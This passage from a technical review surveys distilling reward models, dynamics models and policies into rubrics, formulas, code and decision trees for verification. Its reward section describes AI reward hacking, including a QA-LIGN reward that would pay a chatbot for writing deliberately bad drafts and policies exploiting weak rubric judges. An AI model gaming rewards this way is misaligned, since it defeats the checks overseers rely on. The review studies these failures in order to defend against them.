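They also tested whether editing a readable reward changes the trained model as intended, which ARGO had left open. One fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. When they changed the reward to penalise sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. However, the models were trained only to imitate the highest-scoring answers from a fixed pool, so they had little opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward.

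| Method | Copies a trained reward model? | Source of the reward | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley and Lecue | No | Comparisons of runs | Thresholds and fixed leaf rewards |
| Kalra and Brown | No | Comparisons of runs | Soft branching and leaf rewards |
| Jenner and Gleave | Rewrites one exactly | The trained model | The original network plus a potential |
| Krug and Neider | No | The environment's rewards | Linear formulas and a small machine |
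| ARGO | Yes | The trained model's choices | A language model with a rubric |
| Auto-Rubric | No | 70 preference pairs | A language model with a rubric |
| QA-LIGN | No | Written principles | A language model's answers, then arithmetic |
| Gaebler and colleagues | No | An AI's rankings | A language model's scores, then a weighted sum |

### Which parts of a score can someone prove?

A reader can see from the rubric which criteria the judge is supposed to apply, but there is no proof that the judge's scores follow them. Even if the rubric puts accuracy first, a more accurate answer may get a lower score. The judge is a large neural network, so ARGO replaces an opaque reward model with a readable rubric and another opaque model.

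A reward can be written as a weighted sum, *β*₁*φ*₁ + *β*₂*φ*₂ + …, where each *φ* is a measured feature and each *β* is its weight. By the monotone grammar's rules for sums and positive multiples, the reward never falls as a feature grows if that feature's weight is not negative. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a version with this guarantee by requiring non-negative weights for desirable behaviours and non-positive weights for undesirable ones, except for two criteria about political arguments. It gave similar results to the unrestricted version.

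The guarantee covers only the features as measured. With a large enough penalty on sycophancy, a higher sycophancy score always lowers the reward. But as Gaebler and colleagues point out, the more sycophantic of two answers can still win if the judge mistakenly gives it the lower sycophancy score. The robot's clearance is also measured imperfectly, but engineers can test a distance sensor and state its maximum error. No one has such a figure for a language model's sycophancy scores.

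Reading the arithmetic can still expose serious faults, such as one in QA-LIGN's training reward. The chatbot writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision. If the draft scores *R*₁ and the revision scores *R*₂, the reward is *R*₁ + *R*₂, plus a bonus of 10(*R*₂ − *R*₁) when the revision is better. With the bonus, the total is 11*R*₂ − 9*R*₁, so for a given revision, a worse draft earns more. A perfect revision earns 2 after an equally perfect draft but 20 after the worst possible draft. The safety tests covered only the text after the reflection, so they would not have caught a chatbot that wrote bad drafts on purpose.

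In this field, "monotone" can also describe how a reward model's scores respond to new training data. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adding a preference for an answer to that data raises the answer's score. Sometimes the score falls instead. Non-negative weights don't guarantee this kind of monotonicity.

No one appears to have published a case of distilling a learned reward model through a grammar that guarantees convexity or monotonicity. The sign-restricted sum comes closest, but it does not copy a reward model. For a robot with a handful of numerical inputs, this distillation looks feasible with existing search tools and a monotone grammar. It is harder for a chatbot because texts have no natural order from less to more. "Monotone" therefore has no meaning until the text is converted into numbers, which is currently done by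 another neural network.

### Training a policy against the copy

Small average errors matter more in a reward than in most other components, because training pushes the robot towards a rare state if the distilled reward is too high there. A distilled policy's mistake in a rare state matters only when the robot happens to get there.

Suppose a student matches its teacher except on one answer in a thousand, which it overrates by 10 points, more than the usual gap between good and bad answers. The average error is only 0.01 points. A chatbot that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one the student scores highest has a 63% chance of generating at least one overrated answer, which then wins. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

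Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much a good correlation is worth. They consider a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is *r*, measured on the behaviour of some reference policy. For distillation, we can treat the student as the proxy and the teacher as the true reward. If a new policy never does anything that the reference policy never did, then

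true gain ≥ *rP* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*χ*² − *P*²).

Here *P* is the new policy's average gain on the proxy, and both gains are in standard deviations. *χ*² measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. A policy that keeps a fraction *p* of the reference behaviour has *χ*² = 1/*p* − 1.

If the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a bell curve, a policy that keeps only the best-scoring 5% of the reference behaviour gains 2.06 on the proxy, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. A policy that keeps only the best 1% gains 2.67 on the proxy, but the guarantee falls to −1.8, so it may be much worse than the reference policy. The actual result could be far better than this worst case. The correlation implies nothing about behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

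A policy can also exploit errors in the teacher, the learned reward model being distilled. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a separate model that stood in for the true reward. A policy trained on a distilled copy can exploit errors inherited from the teacher as well as those introduced by distillation.

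In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on rubrics with positive weights, which guaranteed that its reward would never fall when the judge marked another criterion as met. As training went on, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
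|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the chatbot's reward kept rising, but its score on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. ARGO's 76% measures agreement on pairs rather than on single criteria, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it is no reason to expect a safer result.

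A better judge doesn't make up for criteria missing from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, judges using the rubric preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including some statement, so the chatbot wrote longer answers that covered more points and contained more mistakes.

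*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias is consistent, so the policy can exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore trains on a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can rely less on any one flaw.

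After training a policy on a distilled reward, an overseer should also measure the reward's fidelity again on the answers or runs the policy produces, because training steers the policy towards those inputs. Bewley and Lecue's second spacecraft run worked for much the same reason, as the person was still giving feedback after the agent's behaviour had changed. ARGO has not yet been tested this way. Sodhi and colleagues propose editing a rubric, training a chatbot on it and measuring what changes, but they report no such experiment.

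## Can a learned dynamics model be replaced by equations or code?

A verifier needs a dynamics model as well as the policy, because whether a robot's action ends in a collision depends on what happens next. The proof of the braking rule used a formula for the next speed and distance. If a neural network replaced that formula, the verifier would have to analyze the network's weights at every step.

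As in the wet floor example, a correct proof doesn't help if its model is wrong, and a learned model can be wrong wherever its training data had gaps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the training data didn't include the forklifts that drive there, so the shortcut would pass a proof based on that model.

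### How small errors grow

A typical dynamics model predicts one step. To look further ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and the errors build up. Suppose the model's error on a single step is at most *ε*, and one step of the model can move two nearby states at most *L* times as far apart as they were. (*L* is the model's Lipschitz constant.) If the prediction is off by *e*ₖ after *k* steps, the next step stretches that error to at most *Le*ₖ and adds up to *ε* of its own:

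*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *Le*ₖ + *ε*.

Starting from a known state, the error after *k* steps is therefore at most *ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*k*−1)), the bound that Song, Wang and Li (2026) give in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*. An earlier analysis, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also bounds the error over many steps using the one-step error and a Lipschitz constant. For a robot with ten time steps a second and a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound gives:

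| *L* | After 1 second | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1,164 mm |

The bound is the same for a formula as for a network, so replacing the network with a formula helps only if the formula has a smaller one-step error or amplifies errors less. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once. Song and colleagues do something similar, but the model remains a network.

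The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans with a flawed dynamics model, the more it may exploit the model's errors, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward.

In some proofs, model error does not compound. The braking argument covers only one step, from one safe state to the next, and the robot measures its distance and speed again at every step. The argument holds if each step keeps a margin larger than the one-step error. Reachability proofs cover all the states a system could reach over many steps, so they must account for accumulated error.

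### Equations that beat their teacher

Tan and colleagues tried replacing a learned dynamics model on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. It describes how three numbers change over time:

rate of *x* = 10(*y* − *x*)

rate of *y* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

rate of *z* = *xy* − 2.7*z*.

Real measurements rarely come in such convenient variables, so Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and used a random linear map to turn the three numbers into ten. Their network saw only the ten numbers and learned to predict how fast each was changing. A linear encoder compressed the ten numbers to three, a small latent network computed the rates of change of those three, and a linear decoder converted these into rates of change for the ten. Because the encoder and decoder could only take weighted sums, the latent network had to learn the nonlinear dynamics.

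PySR then found three formulas for the latent network in five to ten minutes, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. On a part of the trajectory that Tan and colleagues had kept out of training, the formulas had a mean squared error of 15.7, against 8.2 for the network. After some retraining of the encoder, the formulas' error fell to 12.7. All three errors are small compared with the variance of the data, which is about 8,600.

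On 200 new trajectories from random starting points, the formulas instead had substantially lower error than the network, with or without the retraining. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted the single trajectory it was trained on, learning piecemeal rules that did not apply to others.

Yet the formulas are not the Lorenz equations. Calling the encoder's three outputs *p*, *q* and *r*, the formula for the rate of *q* is

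*p*(−0.34*q* − 4.46) − (*q* + 0.53)(0.01*r*² − 16.31) + 8.72*r*.

Some difference from the Lorenz equations is harmless, since the encoder could choose any linear mixture of the original variables. But the Lorenz equations have no terms above degree two, and a linear change of variables can't introduce one. This formula contains the degree-three term *qr*², so it is wrong whichever mixture the encoder chose. The term's coefficient is small, so it causes little error near the training data. Far enough away, the term outgrows all the others, and a property proved for the formulas there might well be false for the real system.

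The result supports replacing the network with the formulas, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the formulas to audit the network. If the formulas predict the new trajectories much better than the network does, they can't faithfully describe what the network does on those trajectories.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the next position had an *R*² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to find the force law implied by its predictions.

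Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five didn't include distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same search returned Newton's law every time.

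The formulas show that what the transformer had learned about orbits was little help with forces. They don't directly show how it had been computing orbits, because they describe the transformer after its extra training on forces. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves hadn't needed every detail of the board to do so. When trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

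In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result to two design choices. First, Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances hard to compute and forces harder still.

The second was the long history of past positions available to the network. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation with continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal values more accurately (*R*² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they could read the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for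 Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. With a longer history, a network can use Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who selected models by prediction error would therefore discard the one with the force law. That would be a poor choice for verifying a controller, because once a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, whereas a force law only needs an extra term for the thrust.

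### When is there a law to extract?

Extraction came close for the Lorenz system and failed for the planets. Both follow short laws, so that can't explain the difference, but the networks also differed. The Lorenz network had to represent the state with three numbers, kept no history, and had only one part capable of nonlinear computation. The graph networks that yielded force laws earlier were similarly constrained. Lemos and colleagues, cited by Vafa and colleagues, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network with the laws of motion built in. The transformer had none of these restrictions and could predict orbits without computing a force.

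Extraction therefore requires a law that is short in the variables the model uses, and a model component that has to compute that law to work. In the successful cases, researchers knew enough about the answer to set up these conditions, for example by giving the Lorenz encoder three outputs. Liu and colleagues found the force inside their network because they knew to look for it, but they didn't extract an equation. If a search failed on an unfamiliar system, researchers couldn't tell whether no such law exists or the network just hadn't learned it.

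One way around this is to fit a symbolic dynamics model directly to an agent's experience instead of distilling it from a neural network. *Symbolic-Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this with symbolic regression. Kamienny and Lamprier reasoned that many training environments obey physical laws built from elementary operations. On simple domains, the formulas needed less data than neural models and extrapolated better.

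### Writing the model as code

Many environments follow rules that are easier to state as a program than as an equation, such as "if the queue is empty, do nothing". In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the rules of a small simulated world in plain English and asked for a Python function that computes the next state. They accepted the function if it ran without errors and never broke certain declared conditions, called invariants. In one of their worlds, a software team accumulates technical debt, and at certain steps a quarter of the debt, rounded down, turns into new bugs.

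They compared the code with the same language model predicting each state directly from the same rules. Over 24 runs of 20 steps each, the code made no errors, while the direct predictions went wrong in every run. In the software-team world, the code ran at about 15,000 steps per second, against 0.32 for the language model. The 24 runs tested only three programs, one for each world, so they are better evidence that code avoids compounding error than of how often a language model writes correct code.

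In these worlds a predicted state is either right or wrong, so the earlier formula (1 − *ε*)ⁿ applies. If the code is right on every reachable state, *ε* = 0 and its predictions stay exact for runs of any length. But a single wrong branch can make the code fail after a thousand exact steps, when the run first reaches that branch.

The code's author had the rules but the trained networks had only examples, so for a fairer comparison Schwoebel and colleagues also asked for code based on observations alone. The table gives the share of test transitions predicted exactly, both within the normal range of states and at ten times the normal scale.

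| Method | Information | Normal range | Ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Code | 1,000 observed transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Small neural network | The same transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Copying the most similar transition | The same transitions | 17% | 0% |

Without the written rules, code lost most of its advantage over the network in the normal range and was hardly more accurate, but it kept its accuracy at the larger scale.

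Larger language models didn't close the gap. One with 30 billion parameters scored 33%, while the original, with 7 billion, scored 43%. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that random actions rarely built up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. In a follow-up, a program chose the actions that would best distinguish between 108 candidate rules. It identified the right rule in all five cases tried, after about 11 transitions on average. In two of those cases, random actions never produced enough evidence to identify the rule.

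The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's code also fell as the number of interacting rules grew, from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Today's best models are far stronger, so they can probably handle considerably more rules.

Planning with a bad model can be worse than having no model. In the software-team world, a planner using the code scored 7.5, the same as one using the true rules. Random actions scored 3.8, and planning with the language model's direct predictions scored 0. The 0 may be partly due to replies that the planner couldn't parse, which it treated as predictions of no change.

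### Does an agent need the code?

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, studied agents that have to work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. Its score rewards finishing levels in few actions relative to first-time human players.

Rodionov compared four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. The first kept a written hypothesis about how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a working simulator in code. The third was regularly prompted to simplify that code, and the fourth also had tools to replay its recorded actions in the simulator and check that every resulting screen exactly matched the recorded one.

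| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring code didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both levels of effort. The version with replay checks came first every time, though sometimes narrowly and at a higher cost. It also started with templates and other tools, so the checks may not explain its whole lead. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the small differences are unreliable.

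In a follow-up with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that this model came out after the games and that nobody tested it on hidden games. If strong agents perform well without a simulator in code, developers who care only about performance have less reason to make them write one. This matters to an overseer because a verifier can't do much with a prose description.

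### Rules from people, perception from a network

Code and logic need named quantities such as "debt" or "door open", but a robot starts with camera images. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network only for the encoder, which turns an image of a grid world into statements such as "the agent is in this cell", each with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Hand-written rules with no learned parameters then compute the next state. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Under one rule, if the agent moves right and there is no wall in the next cell, it will be in that cell at the next step.

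The rules also help train the encoder, which otherwise gets only a few labels for each run, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. However, the encoder can satisfy some rules without detecting objects correctly. For example, one rule is that if an agent tries to move right but stays put, there must be a wall on its right. The encoder can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent, since the condition then never applies. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the training signal that would change the "if" part of such rules.

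In two grid-world games, their system recognised objects much more accurately than a purely neural model and another hybrid, and its plans were more reliable. Because the rules are separate from the encoder, a user can change the world's behaviour without retraining, such as by making a door open and close periodically. The method assumes that people know all the rules of a deterministic, fully visible world. A proof about the rules would also depend on the encoder having read the first image correctly.

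### Verified against what?

Only two of these projects fit formulas to the outputs of a trained network, and in one of them the aim was diagnosis rather than replacement.

| Work | Source of the formulas, code or rules | Distils a network? | What the researchers compared them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The latent network's outputs | Yes | The simulated Lorenz system |
| Vafa and colleagues | The transformer's force predictions | Yes, to examine it | Newton's law |
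| Kamienny and Lamprier | The agent's experience | No | Neural dynamics models |
| Schwoebel and colleagues | Written rules, or observations in some tests | No | Handwritten simulators |
| Rodionov | An agent's observations | No | Recorded screens, in the replay version |
| Andreoni and colleagues | Rules written by people | No | Taken as correct |

None of them uses a grammar that guarantees the shape of the resulting function. The dissipation potentials described earlier are the closest to a dynamics model with such a guarantee, but they came from materials data rather than an AI system.

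"Verified" also means less here than it did for the braking rule. Schwoebel and colleagues' acceptance checks show that a program runs and respects its invariants. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none handled every case correctly. The researchers could tell because they had written the true simulators. When the right answer isn't known, they suggest generating several programs and looking for disagreements. This caught every error in their test, but it can't catch a mistake that most of the programs share, such as misreading an ambiguous rule in the same way.

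Agreement with recorded data can be just as misleading. After 10,000 transitions, the method that copies the most similar transition reproduced all eight test runs exactly, but predicted only 30% of transitions correctly in a test designed to cover every rule. Rodionov likewise notes that a successful replay shows consistency with past observations, not correctness in states the agent hasn't visited.

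A program for the warehouse robot could follow every written rule and match every log from the main corridor but still be wrong about the shortcut, because forklifts appear in neither the rules nor the logs. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. Rodionov's replay agents had a tool, not mentioned in their instructions, that abandoned a plan at the first mismatch between prediction and outcome, much like the monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues want. A robot with such a monitor would detect an unexpected forklift, but it would still need enough room to stop.

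## Can a policy be replaced by a tree or program and proved safe?

A robot can stop for an unexpected forklift only if its policy has kept enough room to stop. The braking rule keeps that room because a person designed it to. We have no such reason to expect this from a policy learned by a neural network, so researchers have copied learned policies into decision trees and short formulas and tried to prove properties of the copies. Copying a policy is harder than fitting a formula to a fixed table of inputs and outputs, because a policy's outputs affect which inputs it gets next.

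### Why copying the teacher's actions fails

The obvious method, called behaviour cloning, is to let the teacher network control the robot, record each state with the action the teacher chose, and fit a tree to the records. If the warehouse robot's teacher always brakes in time, the records contain no state in which the robot is close to the shelf and still moving fast. A tree that brakes a moment too late will put the robot in such a state, for which it has no training data.

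Errors therefore build up. If the tree has a one in a thousand chance of a mistake at each step, and the robot never returns to the teacher's path after leaving it, the robot spends an average of about 19 steps of a 200-step run off the path. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples that number. If the robot recovered at once from each mistake, the average over 200 steps would be 0.2.

An algorithm called DAgger deals with this drift. It runs the student policy, records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reached, adds these state-action pairs to the data and fits the student again.

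Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Far from the shelf, braking too early loses a little time, but failing to brake at the last safe moment causes a collision. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example in which a student that agrees with the teacher in every state it visits except one earns nothing, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward. So the share of matching actions is a poor measure of a policy's fidelity.

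### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm, VIPER, that deals with both problems. It needs a trained teacher and the teacher's Q-function. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the teacher takes over afterwards. *V*(*s*) is the total if the teacher acts from the start. VIPER then works as follows:

1. Let the teacher drive, and record each state with the teacher's action.
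2. Give each state a weight equal to *V*(*s*) minus the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action, which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree drive, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

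If the worst action loses 1 point far from the shelf and 100 points close to it, a state close to the shelf enters the training set 100 times as often.

The Q-function is the right measure because it gives exactly the reward lost through a mistake. Let *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on be the rewards that the student earns. In a world without randomness, *Q*(*s*₀, *a*₀) = *R*₀ + *V*(*s*₁), so the first action loses *V*(*s*₀) − *R*₀ − *V*(*s*₁). The second loses *V*(*s*₁) − *R*₁ − *V*(*s*₂). When we add up the losses for the whole run, the intermediate values cancel and leave *V*(*s*₀) minus the student's total reward, which is the gap between teacher and student.

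Bastani and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm with these weights has a better performance guarantee than DAgger, as long as the student is accurate in critical states. The proof requires the training problem to be convex, which it isn't for decision trees, so VIPER is only a heuristic for trees.

In the Atari game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. DAgger, which doesn't weight the states, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighting made no difference on average, including on Pong. They suggest that the teacher's Q-function may have been inaccurate, or that their different kind of tree and size limit changed the result. Running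 the student to collect training states has held up much better than weighting those states.

### Three proofs, and what each one covers

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of states and assigns the whole box one action or one simple formula. This structure makes trees much easier to verify than networks, and Bastani and colleagues used it to prove three kinds of property.

The first was robustness, meaning that the action stays the same if every input changes by at most some amount. For a tree, a program can calculate the largest such amount by finding the nearest leaf with a different action. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five random states in Pong. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states for a comparable network, and ran for an hour on the fifth without finishing. Robustness is a weak property, though,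 because a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every game.

The second proof was for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The researchers set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, and the player never loses. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both linear within each region of states, so the solver Z3 can check the claim exactly.

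Z3 returned a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two ways to fix this, adding a rule for those states at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. With either fix, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the player never loses. The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, but it may fail on others that nobody has found.

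The third proof showed that a tree for CartPole was stable, meaning that the pole settles back to upright after a small disturbance. It relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall, so the researchers used a classical control algorithm as the teacher instead. The resulting tree had three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf, and a program proved it stable for all starts within 0.03 of the target in every variable. This is a good result for trees, but the tree did not come from a neural network, and the proof uses an approximation of the cart's equations.

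A fourth check, also on CartPole, showed that another three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, which is a short time for a balancing task.

### Selecting for performance instead of imitation

An engineer replacing a network policy needs the replacement to do the job, even if it chooses different actions. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, tested what difference this makes by evolving formulas in two ways. One search minimised the difference between the formula's actions and a network policy's actions. The other ran each candidate formula in a learned model of the environment and selected those that earned the most reward.

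The two searches, one selecting formulas for reward and the other for imitation, were tested on three tasks. In MountainCar, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Both searches did well there, and even the one-symbol formula "push in the direction you are moving" gets the car to the top. In a version of CartPole, the formulas selected for reward were better at almost every length, and the results of imitation varied much more between runs.

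The third task simulates the difficulties of running industrial equipment such as a wind or gas turbine. It has three controls and delayed, partly hidden effects, so the policy needs 30 time steps of past observations, or 180 numbers. Imitation failed completely. The other search found short formulas that beat the network on the real task, although the network had generally scored higher in the learned model. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had adapted to errors in that model, while the formulas were too simple to do so.

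The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation because it used behaviour cloning, with training states taken only from the network's own runs. DAgger might have done better. But a short formula can't match a complicated network everywhere, and imitation error counts a harmless difference the same as a fatal one of equal size. Selecting formulas for reward avoids that problem, although the finished formula is then no longer a copy of the network.

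### How much does a tree lose?

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much reward drops when a network is converted into a small tree. They also used a method called SYMPOL to train trees directly, without a teacher. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Network | Copied into a tree of depth 5 | Copied into a tree of depth 8 | Tree trained by SYMPOL |
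|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

The copying method was close to DAgger. VIPER did about as well on the three tasks where it could run, which again suggests that its weights matter little for small trees.

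Gradient descent can't normally train a decision tree. A test such as "is the distance below 2 metres?" jumps from no to yes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to work out how to move the threshold. SYMPOL uses the sharp test when the tree acts, but calculates gradients as if the test were a smooth S-shaped curve. The tree that earns the reward in training is therefore the one people later read, with no conversion. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the copied trees.

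Even with direct training, SYMPOL's tree scored about 300 points below the network on LunarLander. Bigger trees can do much better on this task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a tree allowed up to 1,024 leaves scored 233, compared with 149 for its teacher. On simulated robots, however, the paper's trees reached only 56% of the teacher's score for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 46% for Walker2d, a walking one.

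Part of the trouble is that an ordinary tree divides the states into boxes, so it can only approximate the braking rule's curved boundary, *d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*b*, with a staircase. With a tick of a tenth of a second and brakes of 1 metre per second squared, a small tree could brake below 0.6 metres at speeds up to 1 metre per second, and below 2.2 metres at speeds from 1 to 2. This is safe, since the tree brakes whenever the rule does. But at 1.1 metres per second the tree starts braking at 2.2 metres, although the rule doesn't require braking until about 0.7 metres. More steps would bring the tree's braking distances closer to the rule's but make the tree longer.

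*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a grid where the best move depends on which side of a diagonal the agent is on. An ordinary tree needed 9 nodes for a grid five cells wide and 21 for one ten cells wide. A model that could split the grid with one slanted line needed three nodes for every size. Kohler and colleagues allowed tests on the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With at most 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, where ordinary trees fell far short. They also matched the teacher on HalfCheetah but failed on Walker2d and on a hopping robot.

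### Can anyone read the result?

A tree with 1,024 leaves is explicit but hard to read. Testing readability on people is expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements that could replace such tests. They distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, trees and tiny networks. They then rewrote the policies in plain Python with every operation written out, so that no policy benefited from a fast software library.

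The researchers measured the time needed to compute one action to estimate the work of following a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the work of reading all of it. The two measurements can rank a tree and a network differently. Trees were quicker than networks because a decision in a tree follows only one path from top to bottom, but a compact network could be a shorter program than a big tree. Both measurements gave results consistent with earlier studies of human readers, but the researchers ran no such study themselves.

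In the benchmark, short programs could play Pong from 20 input numbers and control HalfCheetah from 17, but none could master Seaquest, an Atari game with 180. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute. No type of policy was best on every task; a small network offered the best compromise on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on both the control tasks and the simulated robots.

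When a tree is short enough, reading it can reveal a fault that testing missed. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava but ignored the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The network policies had the same fault, but nobody could have found it by inspecting them. Training with random goal and lava positions fixed the tree.

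Ringer and Tokic tried to make large trees readable by pruning them. Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy visits least, runs the policy again, and keeps the change only if the reward hasn't fallen too far. It cut one CartPole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On a version of LunarLander, the original tree with 1,024 leaves kept 90% of the teacher's score and a tree with 32 leaves kept 78%, though the scores varied widely from run to run.

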